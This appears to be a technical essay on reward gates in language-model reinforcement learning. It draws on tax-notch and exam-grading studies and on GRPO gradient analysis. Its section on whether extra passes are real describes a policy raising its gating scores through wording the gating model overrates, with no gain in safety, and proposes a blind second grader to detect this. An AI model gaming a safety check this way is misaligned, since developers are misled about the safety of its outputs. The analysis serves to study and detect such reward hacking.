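The later version sorts taxpayers into bins 500 rupees wide and fits a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bins around the notch. The curve estimates how many taxpayers would have been in those bins without the notch. Bunching is the actual number of taxpayers just below the notch minus this estimate. The method leaves out more bins above the notch until the number of taxpayers missing there equals the number of extra taxpayers below.

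Almost 60% of self-employed people reported their incomes in even thousands, and the notches were also at round numbers, so some of the apparent bunching was just rounding. Kleven and Waseem therefore separately analysed people who did not round. For the full sample, they estimated how much bunching was due to rounding by measuring the clustering at round numbers without a notch.

Bunching was sharp at every notch they examined, and there were too few people just above. Waseem's estimates for people who did not round are:

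| | Self-employed | Wage earners |
|---|---|---|
| Excess below the notch, relative to the expected count in one bin | 1.7 to 5.5 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| Share who stay in the dominated region | 51% to 86% | up to about 90% |
| Fall in earnings among people who can adjust | 5% to 15% | mostly 2% to 5% |
| Elasticity | mostly 0.05 to 0.25 | about 0.05 or lower |

In *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, Kleven and Waseem (2013) conclude that most taxpayers in dominated regions do not respond. Their 2012 draft had similar results. It found that 50% to 80% of self-employed people and about 90% of wage earners stayed in these regions, and that elasticities for the self-employed were about 0.1 to 0.3.

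The share of people who stay in the dominated region can be used to estimate how large the bunching would be if everyone could adjust. If a share $a$ of the people expected in that region are still there, the method divides the observed bunching by $1-a$. With 80% still there, the estimate is five times the observed bunching. This correction is probably too small, because the gain from moving to the threshold shrinks with distance, so people further above it should be more likely to stay.

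Some of those people misunderstood the tax. About 15% to 30% of people in dominated regions reported a tax bill that did not match their own reported income, compared with 5% to 10% of people in the bunching range. Almost everyone left the dominated regions within three years, although new people kept arriving.

A 2008 reform provides the most direct evidence that the notches caused the bunching. The government gave wage earners a second tax schedule, with kinks, and let them use whichever produced the lower bill. For anyone who chose correctly, two kinks at higher incomes replaced each notch. Kleven and Waseem found that bunching disappeared at the old notches, except for a small remainder at 500,000 rupees, where many wage earners below the threshold still did not have to file a return. The new kinks caused little or no bunching.

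The comparison between notches and kinks is less certain than the finding that the old bunching disappeared. The draft covers only one year after the reform, and the new system was confusing. About 20% of the people who should have used the kinked schedule calculated their tax with the notched one.

### When people cannot aim precisely

Most Pakistani taxpayers who responded to a notch had incomes right at it, so Kleven and Waseem assumed that people either move exactly to the threshold or do not move. In many other settings, bunching is spread out. Anagol, Davids and colleagues (2024), in *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions*, explain the spread by assuming that each person can choose from only a limited set of incomes. These incomes are spaced at random, and the lumpiness parameter sets the average distance between them.

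For example, someone under the invented tax might want to earn 500,000 rupees but have only two options, 460,000 and 506,000. The second is in the dominated region, but it still leaves the person with almost 29,000 rupees more after tax, which may be worth the extra work. Some people may therefore be in a dominated region because their next-best option is too far away, rather than because they are inattentive or mistaken.

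In this model, a kink produces a symmetric peak with wide tails. A notch produces a hump on the favoured side and a thinner, but not empty, dominated region on the other. Because the bunching is spread out, some of it falls outside the gap in the fitted curve and pulls the curve up, so the usual method underestimates the excess. In simulations by Anagol and colleagues, this method underestimated the elasticity by as much as half, and its 95% confidence intervals missed the true value more than 90% of the time. The simulated data came from their own model of frictions, so these results show that the method can fail badly but don't establish how often it does in practice.

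They also applied their model to tax data from South Africa. Small businesses that paid a tax professional bunched more tightly than others, which suggests they could aim more precisely. The usual method found no clear difference between the two groups, because it reduces the pattern to one total.

### One equation with two unknowns

Even a perfect measurement of bunching does not reveal how strongly people respond. Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2020) prove this in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity*. If $h_0(z)$ is the distribution of incomes without the threshold and $\Delta z$ is the distance from the threshold $z^*$ to the marginal buncher's original income, the amount of bunching is

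$$B = \int_{z^*}^{z^*+\Delta z} h_0(z)\,dz$$

The data give $B$, but $\Delta z$ and the part of $h_0$ under the integral are unknown. The same bunching could come from a wide range of incomes with few people or a narrow range with many. Blomquist and colleagues construct three populations with elasticities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 that produce the same distribution of incomes around a kink.

Economists who fit a smooth curve across the gap assume a shape for $h_0$, and their elasticity estimate depends on that assumption. Bunching at a kink still shows that the elasticity is above zero, as long as people's preferences vary smoothly. At a notch, the width of the hole can identify the elasticity only if the assumed utility function is right. In Pakistan, some people stayed in the dominated regions, which also made the hole's width harder to measure.

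This objection casts more doubt on the estimated elasticities than on the finding that notches cause bunching. Evidence from the 2008 reform also addresses part of it. After the government removed the old notches, the income distribution around them was smooth, as researchers had assumed when fitting the curves, although this was in a different year and under a different tax. To identify an elasticity without assuming the shape of $h_0$, researchers need to observe the same population with and without the threshold, which is rarely possible in tax research but which AI developers can come close to doing.

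### A histogram of gating scores

The tax studies are about people, so for AI they provide a method and an analogy but no evidence that policies hug cutoffs. A taxpayer chooses an income, whereas an optimiser changes a policy's parameters until its outputs score differently. The Pakistani elasticities and the share of people who stayed in dominated regions therefore can't be used to predict how a language model will behave. The counting method still applies because it only requires a distribution of scores with the gate and another without it.

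Getting the second distribution from the starting model takes little compute, but the comparison then includes everything that training changed. A better comparison is with a second training run that uses the same starting model, prompts, KL penalty and number of updates, but gives every output the gated reward regardless of its gating score. The difference between the two runs is the effect of the gate, apart from chance differences in training.

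The table shows invented counts for 1,000 outputs from each run, with a veto at the running example's cutoff of 0.5. The ungated scores follow a normal curve with a mean of 0.45 and a spread of 0.1. The last two columns show two other ways to reach the gated run's 67.9% pass rate.

| Gating score | Ungated run | Gated run | If every score rose equally | If passing outputs only became more common |
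|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.35 | 159 | 121 | 25 | 74 |
| 0.35 to 0.40 | 150 | 79 | 47 | 70 |
| 0.40 to 0.45 | 191 | 79 | 96 | 89 |
| 0.45 to 0.50 | 191 | 42 | 153 | 88 |
| **0.50 to 0.55** | **150** | **418** | **193** | **330** |
| 0.55 to 0.60 | 92 | 183 | 190 | 202 |
| 0.60 to 0.65 | 44 | 55 | 146 | 97 |
| Above 0.65 | 23 | 23 | 150 | 50 |

The gated run has 370 more outputs above the cutoff than the ungated run, and 370 fewer below it. Just above the cutoff, the gated run has 418 outputs and the ungated run has 150, an excess of 268, or 1.8 times the expected count. Just below the cutoff, 149 of the expected 191 outputs (78%) are missing.

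The extra outputs come from below the cutoff, whereas the extra taxpayers at a tax notch come from above. Both runs also have 1,000 outputs, so their totals must match. A tax, however, can change the number of taxpayers by pushing some people out of registered work.

The pass rate alone would not reveal this pattern. If every score had risen by about 0.1, the pass rate would be the same, but only 193 outputs would be just above the cutoff, and 150 instead of 23 would score above 0.65.

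The last column follows the KL calculation from the previous section, in which passing outputs keep their proportions relative to one another. Each kind of passing output becomes 2.2 times as common, which accounts for 180 of the 268 extra outputs just above the cutoff. The other 88 need a different explanation. For example, training might have turned near misses into narrow passes without making high scores more common.

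With 1,000 outputs, a count of 150 typically varies by about 11 between samples, so sampling variation could not produce an excess of 268. Random variation in training is a bigger concern, because two runs with identical settings can produce different policies. Developers would need several runs of each kind to measure that variation. If the gating model gives round scores such as 0.5 unusually often, it should do so in both runs, so comparing them removes most of the rounding problem that Kleven and Waseem faced.

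The histogram can also fail to show a real effect of the cutoff. In the running example with a penalty on higher scores, the best mean score was 0.77, and only about 4% of outputs scored between 0.5 and 0.6. The histogram would therefore have no spike just past the cutoff, even though the cutoff determined where the policy settled. Retraining with a cutoff of 0.6 would show the effect, because the best mean score would move to 0.87. A policy's spread thus acts like lumpiness in the model of Anagol and colleagues, since it limits how precisely the policy can control its scores.

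### Outputs left below the cutoff

The presence of taxpayers in a dominated region is evidence that something prevents people from responding to the tax. Similarly, outputs just below a gate's cutoff can be evidence that training has not found the best policy. In the running example, raising an output's score from 0.49 to 0.50 loses 0.001 in reward and gains 1. Economists would not call this strict domination, because the higher score still involves a small loss. But the developer wrote the reward, so we know that crossing the cutoff increases it without having to guess at preferences.

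In the invented histogram, 42 outputs remain just below the cutoff, or 22% of the expected number. Some of these may be optimal, because a strong KL penalty can make it best to leave some outputs there, as it did at $\beta = 0.5$ in the earlier example. Developers should first calculate how many failures the penalty would leave and then look for an explanation for the rest. The policy may need more training, or it may be unable to control its scores that precisely. If the share just below the cutoff is still falling from one saved version to the next, more training would probably reduce it further.

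Under an override gate, some outputs, like the stub in the Llama 2 example, receive a higher reward for failing than they would for passing, so they should not count as failures of optimisation. A developer can identify them by comparing each failing output's gating score with the gated reward it would receive if it passed.

### Whether the extra passes are real

A spike just past the cutoff does not show whether the outputs there improved. The histogram would look the same whether a reply that moved from 0.47 to 0.52 became safer or only gained wording that the gating model scores too highly.

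A study of New York exam scores shows how to tell the difference. The Regents Examinations are high-school exit exams scored from 0 to 100, with important cutoffs at 55 and 65. Until 2012, teachers at a student's own school graded them. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (2019), Dee, Dobbie and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to the scores from about 1.6 million exams from 2004 to 2010, as in the tax studies. They found too few scores just below each cutoff and too many at or just above it. The missing and extra scores were similar in number.

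They estimate that teachers inflated about 44% of the scores that would otherwise have fallen just short, or about 6% of all exams. Students could hardly have produced the spikes, because they did not have the charts that convert raw points into final scores and so could not aim for exactly 65.

The spikes were also wider where teachers could only change scores in larger steps. On the English exam, one extra point on an essay typically raised the final score by about four points, so a teacher could lift a 63 to 67 but not to 65, and the extra scores extended a few points past the cutoff. In mathematics and science, where teachers could award smaller amounts of credit, most of the extra scores were exactly at the cutoff.

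Two later changes in grading showed that the extra passes came from how teachers graded the exams rather than from what students knew. In 2011 the state ordered schools to stop re-scoring exams that fell just below a cutoff, and manipulation fell by about 80%. In 2012 teachers from other schools took over the grading, and the manipulation disappeared.

A pass can still have large consequences when it is a poor measure of quality. An inflated score raised students' chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered their chance of meeting the requirements for a more advanced diploma by about 10 points. Dee and colleagues suggest that some students who would otherwise have repeated the course moved on without learning the basics.

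The comparison with AI is again an analogy. In New York, teachers raised the scores, apparently often to help their students. A trained policy instead changes its own outputs, and a gating model has no motive to help. Developers can still use a second grader, and more directly than New York did. They can have two graders score the same outputs, whereas the state changed graders between one group of students and the next.

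The second grader should play no part in training and should judge outputs from both sides of the cutoff without seeing their gating scores. Suppose it labels outputs from the invented histogram as safe or unsafe. In the ungated run, it labels 60% of the outputs between 0.50 and 0.55 safe (90 of 150) and 40% of those between 0.35 and 0.50. If the gated run's extra passes were as good as their scores indicate, about 60% of its 418 outputs between 0.50 and 0.55, or 251, would be safe.

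Suppose the grader finds only 197 safe outputs instead. If the 150 outputs expected without the gate are still 60% safe, they account for 90 of these. The other 268 include only 107 safe outputs, or 40%, the same rate as among the ungated outputs below the cutoff, so the gating scores rose without any improvement in safety. The number of false acceptances between 0.50 and 0.55 would have grown from 60 to 221, while the pass rate more than doubled.

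Grading only the outputs that pass could hide this result. A developer who saw that 47% of the gated outputs between 0.50 and 0.55 were safe would not know whether the gating model had always been that inaccurate near its cutoff or had become less accurate as the policy trained against it. The ungated outputs on both sides of the cutoff provide a baseline for comparison. The check also depends on the second grader making different mistakes from the gating model. If both overrate the same wording, the second grader will wrongly rate the extra passes as safe.

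## Why gradients vanish or turn noisy around a hard gate

A policy can keep failing a gate even when passing would earn it far more reward, because far from the cutoff the gradient is tiny and an estimate of it from a few outputs is mostly noise. The jump in the reward doesn't cause this by itself, since policy gradients still exist when the reward jumps.

### Why the expected reward is smooth

For a language model, the expected reward on a prompt $x$ is a sum over all possible replies:

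$$J = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)$$

The expected reward is the sum of each possible reply's reward times its probability. Each reply's reward is fixed, and training changes only the probabilities. These vary smoothly with the policy's parameters, so the expected reward does too. A small update makes passing replies slightly more or less common, but it doesn't move any particular reply across the cutoff.

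Random noise in continuous actions has the same smoothing effect. In *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) study simulated robots whose actions include Gaussian noise, and note that the expected cost is differentiable even where the cost of a single action jumps. In the running example, with a spread of 0.1 and a cutoff of 0.5, raising the mean score from 0.500 to 0.501 increases the pass rate by about 0.4 percentage points.

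### How far the gate's pull reaches

The slope of the passing reward with respect to the mean score $\mu$ determines how strongly the gate pushes the policy's scores up. In the running example, this slope is 3.99 at the cutoff and, as calculated earlier, exceeds the penalty of 0.1 per unit of score only when the mean is within 0.27 of the cutoff. At a mean of 0.2 the slope is only 0.044, so training lowers the policy's scores further, even though raising the mean to 0.77 would increase its expected reward from about −0.02 to 0.92.

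A wider spread extends the pull, because more of the policy's outputs land near the cutoff. At a spread of 0.2, the pull exceeds the penalty up to 0.49 from the cutoff, so the policy at 0.2 would climb. But the best expected reward falls from 0.920 to 0.894. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2024) describes the general tradeoff, in which randomness makes the objective smoother and easier to optimise but moves it further from the original problem. At a spread of 0.01, the pull exceeds the penalty only within 0.035 of the cutoff. A policy that becomes less varied while it is still failing can therefore end up with too little pull to reach the gate.

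### How noisy the estimate is

Training has to estimate the pull from sampled outputs. Without a baseline, a single output with gating score $s$ gives the estimate $(s-\mu)/\sigma^2$ if it passes and zero if it fails. The signal-to-noise ratio is the average of this estimate divided by its standard deviation. With $z = (\tau-\mu)/\sigma$, the number of standard deviations from the mean up to the cutoff, and $\phi$ again the height of the standard normal curve, it equals

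$$\frac{\phi(z)}{\sqrt{z\,\phi(z) + 1 - \Phi(z) - \phi(z)^2}}$$

Averaging over $n$ outputs multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by $\sqrt{n}$. The last column of the table shows how many outputs are needed for the signal to equal the noise.

| Mean score | Pass rate | Pull | Signal-to-noise ratio, one output | Outputs needed for a ratio of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 3.99 | 0.68 | 2 |
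| 0.4 | 15.9% | 2.42 | 0.41 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 2.3% | 0.54 | 0.15 | 44 |
| 0.2 | 0.13% | 0.044 | 0.037 | about 750 |
| 0.1 | 0.003% | 0.0013 | 0.006 | about 32,000 |

At a mean of 0.1, nearly every batch contains no passing output, so the estimated gradient is zero. In the rare batch that contains one, the estimate is far too large. Multiplying the reward by ten wouldn't help, because it would also multiply the noise by ten.

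Subtracting the average reward as a baseline makes little difference to a policy that mostly fails, since its average reward is already close to zero. The baseline matters much more when most outputs pass. At a mean of 0.7, where 97.7% of outputs pass, the ratio is 0.06 without a baseline and 0.15 with one. Without the baseline, every passing output pushes the policy toward that output, and most of those pushes cancel.

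### Gradients taken through the reward itself

The estimate above is a score-function estimate, where "score" means $\nabla \log \pi$, not the gating score. It needs only the reward's value. A pathwise gradient instead uses the reward's slope, which is how each sampled output's reward would change if the output moved slightly. For smooth rewards, the pathwise gradient is often much less noisy.

The pathwise gradient fails at a step because the slope is zero on both sides of the cutoff and samples almost never land exactly on it. Suh and colleagues show that every sampled gradient is then zero, although the true gradient is not. The sample variance is also zero, so the estimate looks certain. In the running example, the pathwise gradient would reflect only the cost and equal −0.1 everywhere. A policy starting at the best mean, 0.77, would therefore lower its mean past the cutoff and keep going.

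Something similar happened in one of their simulations, in which a ball has to hit a pivoting bar and transfer as much momentum to it as possible. The best throw is close to one that misses the bar. Pathwise gradients pushed the throw until it missed, and it never recovered, while optimization with the score-function estimate settled on a throw that hit the bar with a safe margin.

Replacing the step with a steep ramp makes the pathwise gradient correct on average, but not in a typical batch. Suppose the step is at 0.5, the ramp is 0.001 wide, and the policy's mean output is 0.5. Only 0.4% of outputs land on the ramp, where the slope is 1,000. The gradient estimates average 3.99, which is correct, but 67% of batches of 100 outputs have none on the ramp, so their estimate is zero. Suh and colleagues call this "empirical bias".

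The jump is not always the main problem in practice. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, reproduced the bias in these controlled examples. But on standard robot-control tasks, they got strong results by weighting the two kinds of estimate according to their noise at each time step, without checking for jumps. Language-model training normally avoids the pathwise problem because a sampled word can't be changed by a small amount, so it relies on score-function estimates, which are noisy.

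### When rewards barely vary, so does the policy

Noise is only part of the difficulty, because even an exact gradient can be too small to be useful. Suppose one parameter $\theta$ controls the chance of passing a veto, so that the pass rate is $p = \text{sigmoid}(\theta)$. The slope of the pass rate is then

$$\frac{dp}{d\theta} = p(1-p)$$

which is also the variance of a reward that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. It is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.022 at 2.3% and 0.001 at 0.13%. The values are the same at 97.7% and 99.87%, so the gradient also shrinks as the policy approaches success.

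Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a version of this for language models in general. For rewards between −1 and 1, the gradient for a prompt satisfies

$$\|\nabla J(x)\| \le 6\,L\,\gamma\,\big(\text{standard deviation of the reward}\big)^{2/3}$$

where $L$ is the length of the reply in tokens and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the parameters can affect the network's raw outputs. The average reward does not appear in the bound. If every likely reply earns nearly the same reward, the gradient is small whether that reward is excellent or terrible.

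A veto easily creates this situation because a reply that scores 0.49 gets no more reward than one that scores 0.10. An override gate preserves such differences by rewarding failing outputs with their gating score. If passing still earns 1, the override gate's pull at a mean of 0.2 is about 1.02, more than ten times the cost, while the veto's is 0.044.

Razin and colleagues looked for the effect in seven text-generation datasets, using the small language models GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of the datasets, the starting model's rewards were low and almost identical on many prompts. Two of these three involved answering questions about stories and describing tables. In those two, the initial variation in a prompt's reward correlated with how much reinforcement learning changed that prompt's average reward (0.48 and 0.46). For supervised training on example answers, the correlations were only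 0.05 and 0.16.

Those correlations could just mean the models never found good replies to learn from. To rule this out, the researchers also trained classifiers with so few possible answers that they could calculate the gradient exactly. They first taught each model several random labels per item, then rewarded a single label. On some items, the model had already learned to avoid the rewarded label. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those items in a reasonable time, whereas supervised training did so quickly.

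On the question-answering dataset, reinforcement learning reached an average training reward of 0.10. Raising the learning rate, raising the sampling temperature and adding a bonus for varied outputs are common adjustments, but each lowered the reward. A higher learning rate enlarges the updates from every prompt, so the stalled prompts still contribute almost nothing compared with the others. More randomness helps in the running example because half of the random variation is upward, toward the cutoff, but in a language model it spreads over an enormous number of replies, most of them no better.

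Supervised training before reinforcement learning raised the reward to 0.54. With only 1% of the labelled prompts and 40% of the usual training steps, the final reward was still 96% as high. The equivalent for a gate would be a small set of outputs that pass. These experiments used small models and ungated rewards, so they support the mechanism more than any particular training method for gates.

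### An accurate gating model can still teach slowly

Improving a gating model's accuracy doesn't necessarily help a stalled policy. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a lower bound on the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount that scales as the reward's variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the lower bound is ten times higher. The bound does not depend on accuracy, because accuracy measures only how a reward model ranks replies, not how far apart it scores them.

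They tested this by training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models. A strong reward model stood in for human judgement and provided the "true" reward. One of the training rewards ranked every pair of replies as the true reward did, but with much smaller gaps between scores. Its variance on a common scale was 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for five ordinary reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own replies correctly. The perfectly accurate model still raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate ones.

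After one pass through the data, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in training reward and at 0.83 with the gain in true reward. The advantage of high variance was partly temporary. With longer training on an inaccurate reward model, true reward levelled off sooner and could fall because of reward hacking.

A hard gate can turn widely spread scores into rewards with almost no variance. If all of a policy's outputs score between 0.1 and 0.4 and the cutoff is 0.5, even a perfect gating model gives them the same reward as a model that rejects everything.

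### Groups with identical rewards

GRPO makes this problem easy to count, because it compares each reply only with others in its group. If every reply in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the policy nothing. For a pass/fail reward with pass rate $p$ and groups of $G$ replies, *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) gives the probability of such a group as

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

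At a pass rate of 2.3%, 83% of groups of eight replies contain no pass, and at 97.7%, the same share contain no failure. At 50%, fewer than 1% of groups are all passes or all failures. Larger groups help but take more compute, and at a pass rate of 2.3%, even 64 replies per prompt would leave 23% of groups without a pass.

Uniform groups, in which every response gets the same reward, are common in real training. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that 28% to 45% of groups were uniform when models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters were trained on mathematics. In one 1.5-billion-parameter model, 25% of groups were all wrong and 15% were all correct. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports that 59% of the steps in a run on competition mathematics produced uniform groups, and that the share rose from 54% early in training to 62% late. In a uniform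 group, only the KL penalty contributes to the gradient.

The formula predicts this rise over time for a policy whose pass rate on many prompts is approaching 100%. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) found the same pattern in models trained to operate phone apps. After training, groups with little variation had become dominant, especially where the average reward was close to 1.

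He and colleagues also found that the share of uniform groups in the first 100 steps explained 62% of the differences in final accuracy across 245 training setups. Uniform groups may not have caused all of those differences, because the setups also varied in model size and problem difficulty, which affect accuracy directly. A small model on hard problems would produce more all-wrong groups, and it would score lower even if those groups had no effect on training.

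### What dividing by the standard deviation does

Suppose one reply in a group of eight passes a veto and earns $h$, while the other seven earn 0. The group's mean is $h/8$ and its standard deviation is $h\sqrt{7}/8$, so the passing reply's advantage is $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.65, whatever $h$ is. Each failing reply gets −0.38. A lone pass worth 0.6 therefore produces the same update as a lone pass worth 1.0. The difference between those rewards affects the update only when both appear in the same group. If the other six replies fail, the two passing replies get advantages of 1.11 and 2.22.

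When nearly everything passes, the signs are reversed, and a single failure gets −2.65. So near the end of training, a policy receives no correction from the gate in most groups and a large correction in a few.

*GDPO* (2026) describes a related loss of information when developers add several rewards together before normalising. With two pass/fail rewards and two replies per group, total rewards of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as total rewards of 0 and 2. The paper's method keeps these cases distinct by normalising each reward separately. With a gate, however, normalising the rewards separately and then adding them would let a high gated reward make up for failing the gate, which the gate was meant to prevent. Some developers instead leave out the division by the standard deviation. The only passing reply in a group then gets an advantage of 0.53 if its reward is 0.6, and 0.88 if its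 reward is 1.0.

The division has a more serious effect if part of the reward lies outside the gate, as the cost does in the running example. In a group where every output fails, the rewards differ only because of the cost, by a few hundredths at most. Dividing by the standard deviation scales these differences up to a standard deviation of 1, so the output with the lowest gating score gets the largest advantage.

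At a mean of 0.3, all-fail groups push the policy's scores down about as hard as mixed groups push them up, and are five times as common. The policy therefore moves away from the cutoff, although moving closer would increase its expected reward. With groups of eight, and without clipping or the KL penalty, the gate's upward push is the stronger one only within about 0.13 of the cutoff, instead of 0.27. Above the cutoff, all-pass groups push scores down in the same way. As a result, the policy settles at a margin of about 0.13 and fails about 9% of the time, whereas the policy with the highest expected reward has a margin of 0.27 and fails 0.3% of the time.

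Making the penalty smaller barely changes this result, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels its size. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) proves that the weight on a small graded reward has no effect in groups where every attempt fails, as long as differences in that reward are large enough to dominate the other terms in the standard deviation. In the paper's experiments with language-model agents, varying the weight tenfold did not consistently change the size of the advantages, and training collapsed every time. A length penalty or formatting bonus applied outside a veto could cause the same problem, even with a small weight.

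### Sampling until the group is mixed

One remedy is to discard uniform groups and sample new prompts until the batch is full. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, calls this dynamic sampling. Adding it raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%, the largest gain of any step in the paper. Dynamic sampling was added after four other changes, so the gain might be different without them.

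The extra sampling can take a lot of compute. At a pass rate of 2.3%, a developer would need to sample about six groups of eight, on average, to find one with a pass. In a comparison by He and colleagues, dynamic sampling raised accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 65.0% to 68.3% but required 1.8 times as many replies. Dropping the uniform groups without replacing them reached 67.1% with no extra replies. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026) reports that an adaptive version of dynamic sampling cut the time per training step by 53%.

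Dynamic sampling also changes which prompts the policy trains on. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises it for discarding the hardest and easiest prompts, which concentrates training on those of medium difficulty. With a safety gate, the discarded prompts would include those to which the policy almost always gives unsafe replies.

### Adding contrast to uniform groups

Another approach, from He et al., keeps the uniform groups but adds invented reward values when calculating each group's mean and standard deviation. These values are lower than the real rewards in an all-correct group, so every reply gets a positive advantage, and higher in an all-wrong group, so every reply gets a negative one. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy from 58.6% to 67.2%. Applying it only to all-wrong groups gave 63.2%, and applying it only to all-correct groups gave 60.8%.

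Yang, Wang and colleagues had less success with a similar method in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026). They trained only on problems that the starting model had solved in all eight attempts, and added two or three rewards of zero to each group. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks for two sizes of the Qwen3 model.

| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
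| None | 28.2 | 35.8 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 28.9 | 38.7 |
| Two added zeros | 29.2 | 32.9 |
| Three added zeros | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| Higher sampling temperature | 29.7 | 38.1 |
| Two deliberately wrong solutions per group | 31.5 | 41.2 |

Adding zeros helped the smaller model and harmed the larger one. The zeros push up every sampled reply equally, much like removing the baseline. In the running example, removing the baseline cut the signal-to-noise ratio from 0.15 to 0.06 at a mean of 0.7. Adding deliberately wrong solutions worked better on both models. Yang and colleagues instructed the policy to solve the problem incorrectly, so each group contained real mistakes to learn from. For a gate that nearly every output passes, the equivalent would be to add realistic outputs that fail.

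### Grading outputs on each side of the gate

Developers can also give different rewards to outputs on the same side of a gate without letting a failure earn more than a pass. In HERO, a method from Meta, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, check each mathematical answer with a rule and also score it with a reward model. They then rescale the reward model's scores separately among the wrong and the right answers:

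$$r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha\, q & \text{if the answer fails the check} \\ 1 - \beta + 2\beta\, q & \text{if it passes} \end{cases}$$

Here $q$ runs from 0 for the lowest-scoring answer on that side of the check to 1 for the highest. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.05, failing answers get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and passing answers get rewards between 0.95 and 1.05. Groups in which every answer fails or every answer passes now contain reward differences that the policy can learn from.

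A 4-billion-parameter model trained with HERO on problems with easily checked answers averaged 62.0 on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 58.3 when trained with the rule alone and 56.4 with the reward model alone. On two benchmarks with answers that are hard to check by rule, the scores were 66.3, 57.1 and 54.6, respectively. Some of the gain comes from HERO giving more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely.

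Grading the failures mattered more than grading the passes. With ordinary pass rewards and graded failures, the score rose from 59.4 to 61.4 on the easily checked problems and from 62.2 to 68.4 on the others. This fits the calculations for a veto, where a policy that rarely passes can learn almost only from differences among its failures.

In an all-fail group, however, the reward model's grades are the only signal, so the update depends entirely on their accuracy. If training also divides by the group's standard deviation, a range of ±0.05 in those grades has the same effect as a range of ±0.5. At a pass rate of 2.3%, the grades would determine the direction of 83% of the updates. In tests by Tao and colleagues on answers that are hard to check, the reward model accepted 18% of the wrong answers even at the strictest of four thresholds. A policy could therefore learn to earn higher grades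 without getting any closer to passing.

### Starting closer to the cutoff

A curriculum avoids the flat region by keeping the task within the policy's reach. In the running example, a policy with a mean of 0.2 can't reach a cutoff of 0.5, but it can reach one of 0.3, which is 0.1 away. Training against the lower cutoff would raise its mean to about 0.57. About 76% of its outputs would then pass a cutoff of 0.5, and training could continue from there. The same plan works with GRPO's shorter reach of 0.13, although the first stage would raise the mean only to 0.43.

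Suh and colleagues suggest a related curriculum for simulators, which would start with smoothed physics and gradually make it more realistic, but they did not test it. In measurements by He and colleagues, both easy and hard problems produced many uniform groups, and models learned best from problems of intermediate difficulty. Problems become easier for the policy as it improves, so a developer would have to keep measuring pass rates and replace the problems that the policy has mastered.

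## Sigmoid and multiplicative soft gates

A soft gate spreads the jump in reward at the cutoff over a range of gating scores, so an output that falls short still receives part of the gated reward. This rewards a failing policy for improving, but it also rewards outputs that still fail. Whether a soft gate helps depends largely on how much reward it gives to outputs that fail badly.

### The sigmoid gate

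The usual soft version of a veto multiplies the gated reward $h$ by a sigmoid centred on the cutoff:

$$r = h \cdot \text{sigmoid}\big(k(s-\tau)\big)$$

The steepness $k$ sets how quickly the gate opens. An output exactly at the cutoff earns half of $h$, and as $k$ grows, the gate approaches a veto. Writing $p$ for the value of the sigmoid, the slope of the reward in the gating score is

$$\frac{dr}{ds} = k\,h\,p(1-p)$$

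The slope peaks at $kh/4$ at the cutoff, where $p$ is one half, and shrinks equally on both sides.

In the running example, the gated reward is 1, the cutoff is 0.5 and each unit of gating score costs 0.1. Suppose the policy is deterministic, so its spread is zero. Under a veto it would rest exactly at the cutoff. Under the sigmoid gate it rests above the cutoff, at the point where the slope equals the cost $c$. If $kh$ is much larger than $c$, the margin there is close to

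$$\frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{kh}{c}$$

Because the slope is symmetric, it also equals the cost at the same distance below the cutoff. This distance is the gate's reach. A policy that starts within reach of the cutoff raises its score towards it, while a policy that starts further below lowers its score to reduce the cost. Leakage is the share of $h$ that the gate gives to outputs below the cutoff.

| Steepness $k$ | Slope at the cutoff | Resting margin and reach | Share of $h$ paid 0.1 below the cutoff | Share paid 0.2 below |
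|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.46 | 27% | 12% |
| 20 | 5 | 0.26 | 12% | 1.8% |
| 50 | 12.5 | 0.12 | 0.7% | 0.005% |
| 100 | 25 | 0.07 | 0.005% | almost nothing |

A steeper gate leaks less reward below the cutoff, but its learning signal doesn't extend as far down, and the policy can settle closer to the cutoff. Both the signal and the leakage come from the sigmoid's lower tail, so changing $k$ can't improve one without worsening the other.

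A real policy's outputs vary, which already softens a hard gate. With a spread of 0.1, the pass rate rises with the mean score along a curve that nearly matches a sigmoid with $k = 17$. This is why the hard gate in the earlier calculation gave a margin of 0.27, almost the same margin as a sigmoid gate with $k = 20$ and no spread.

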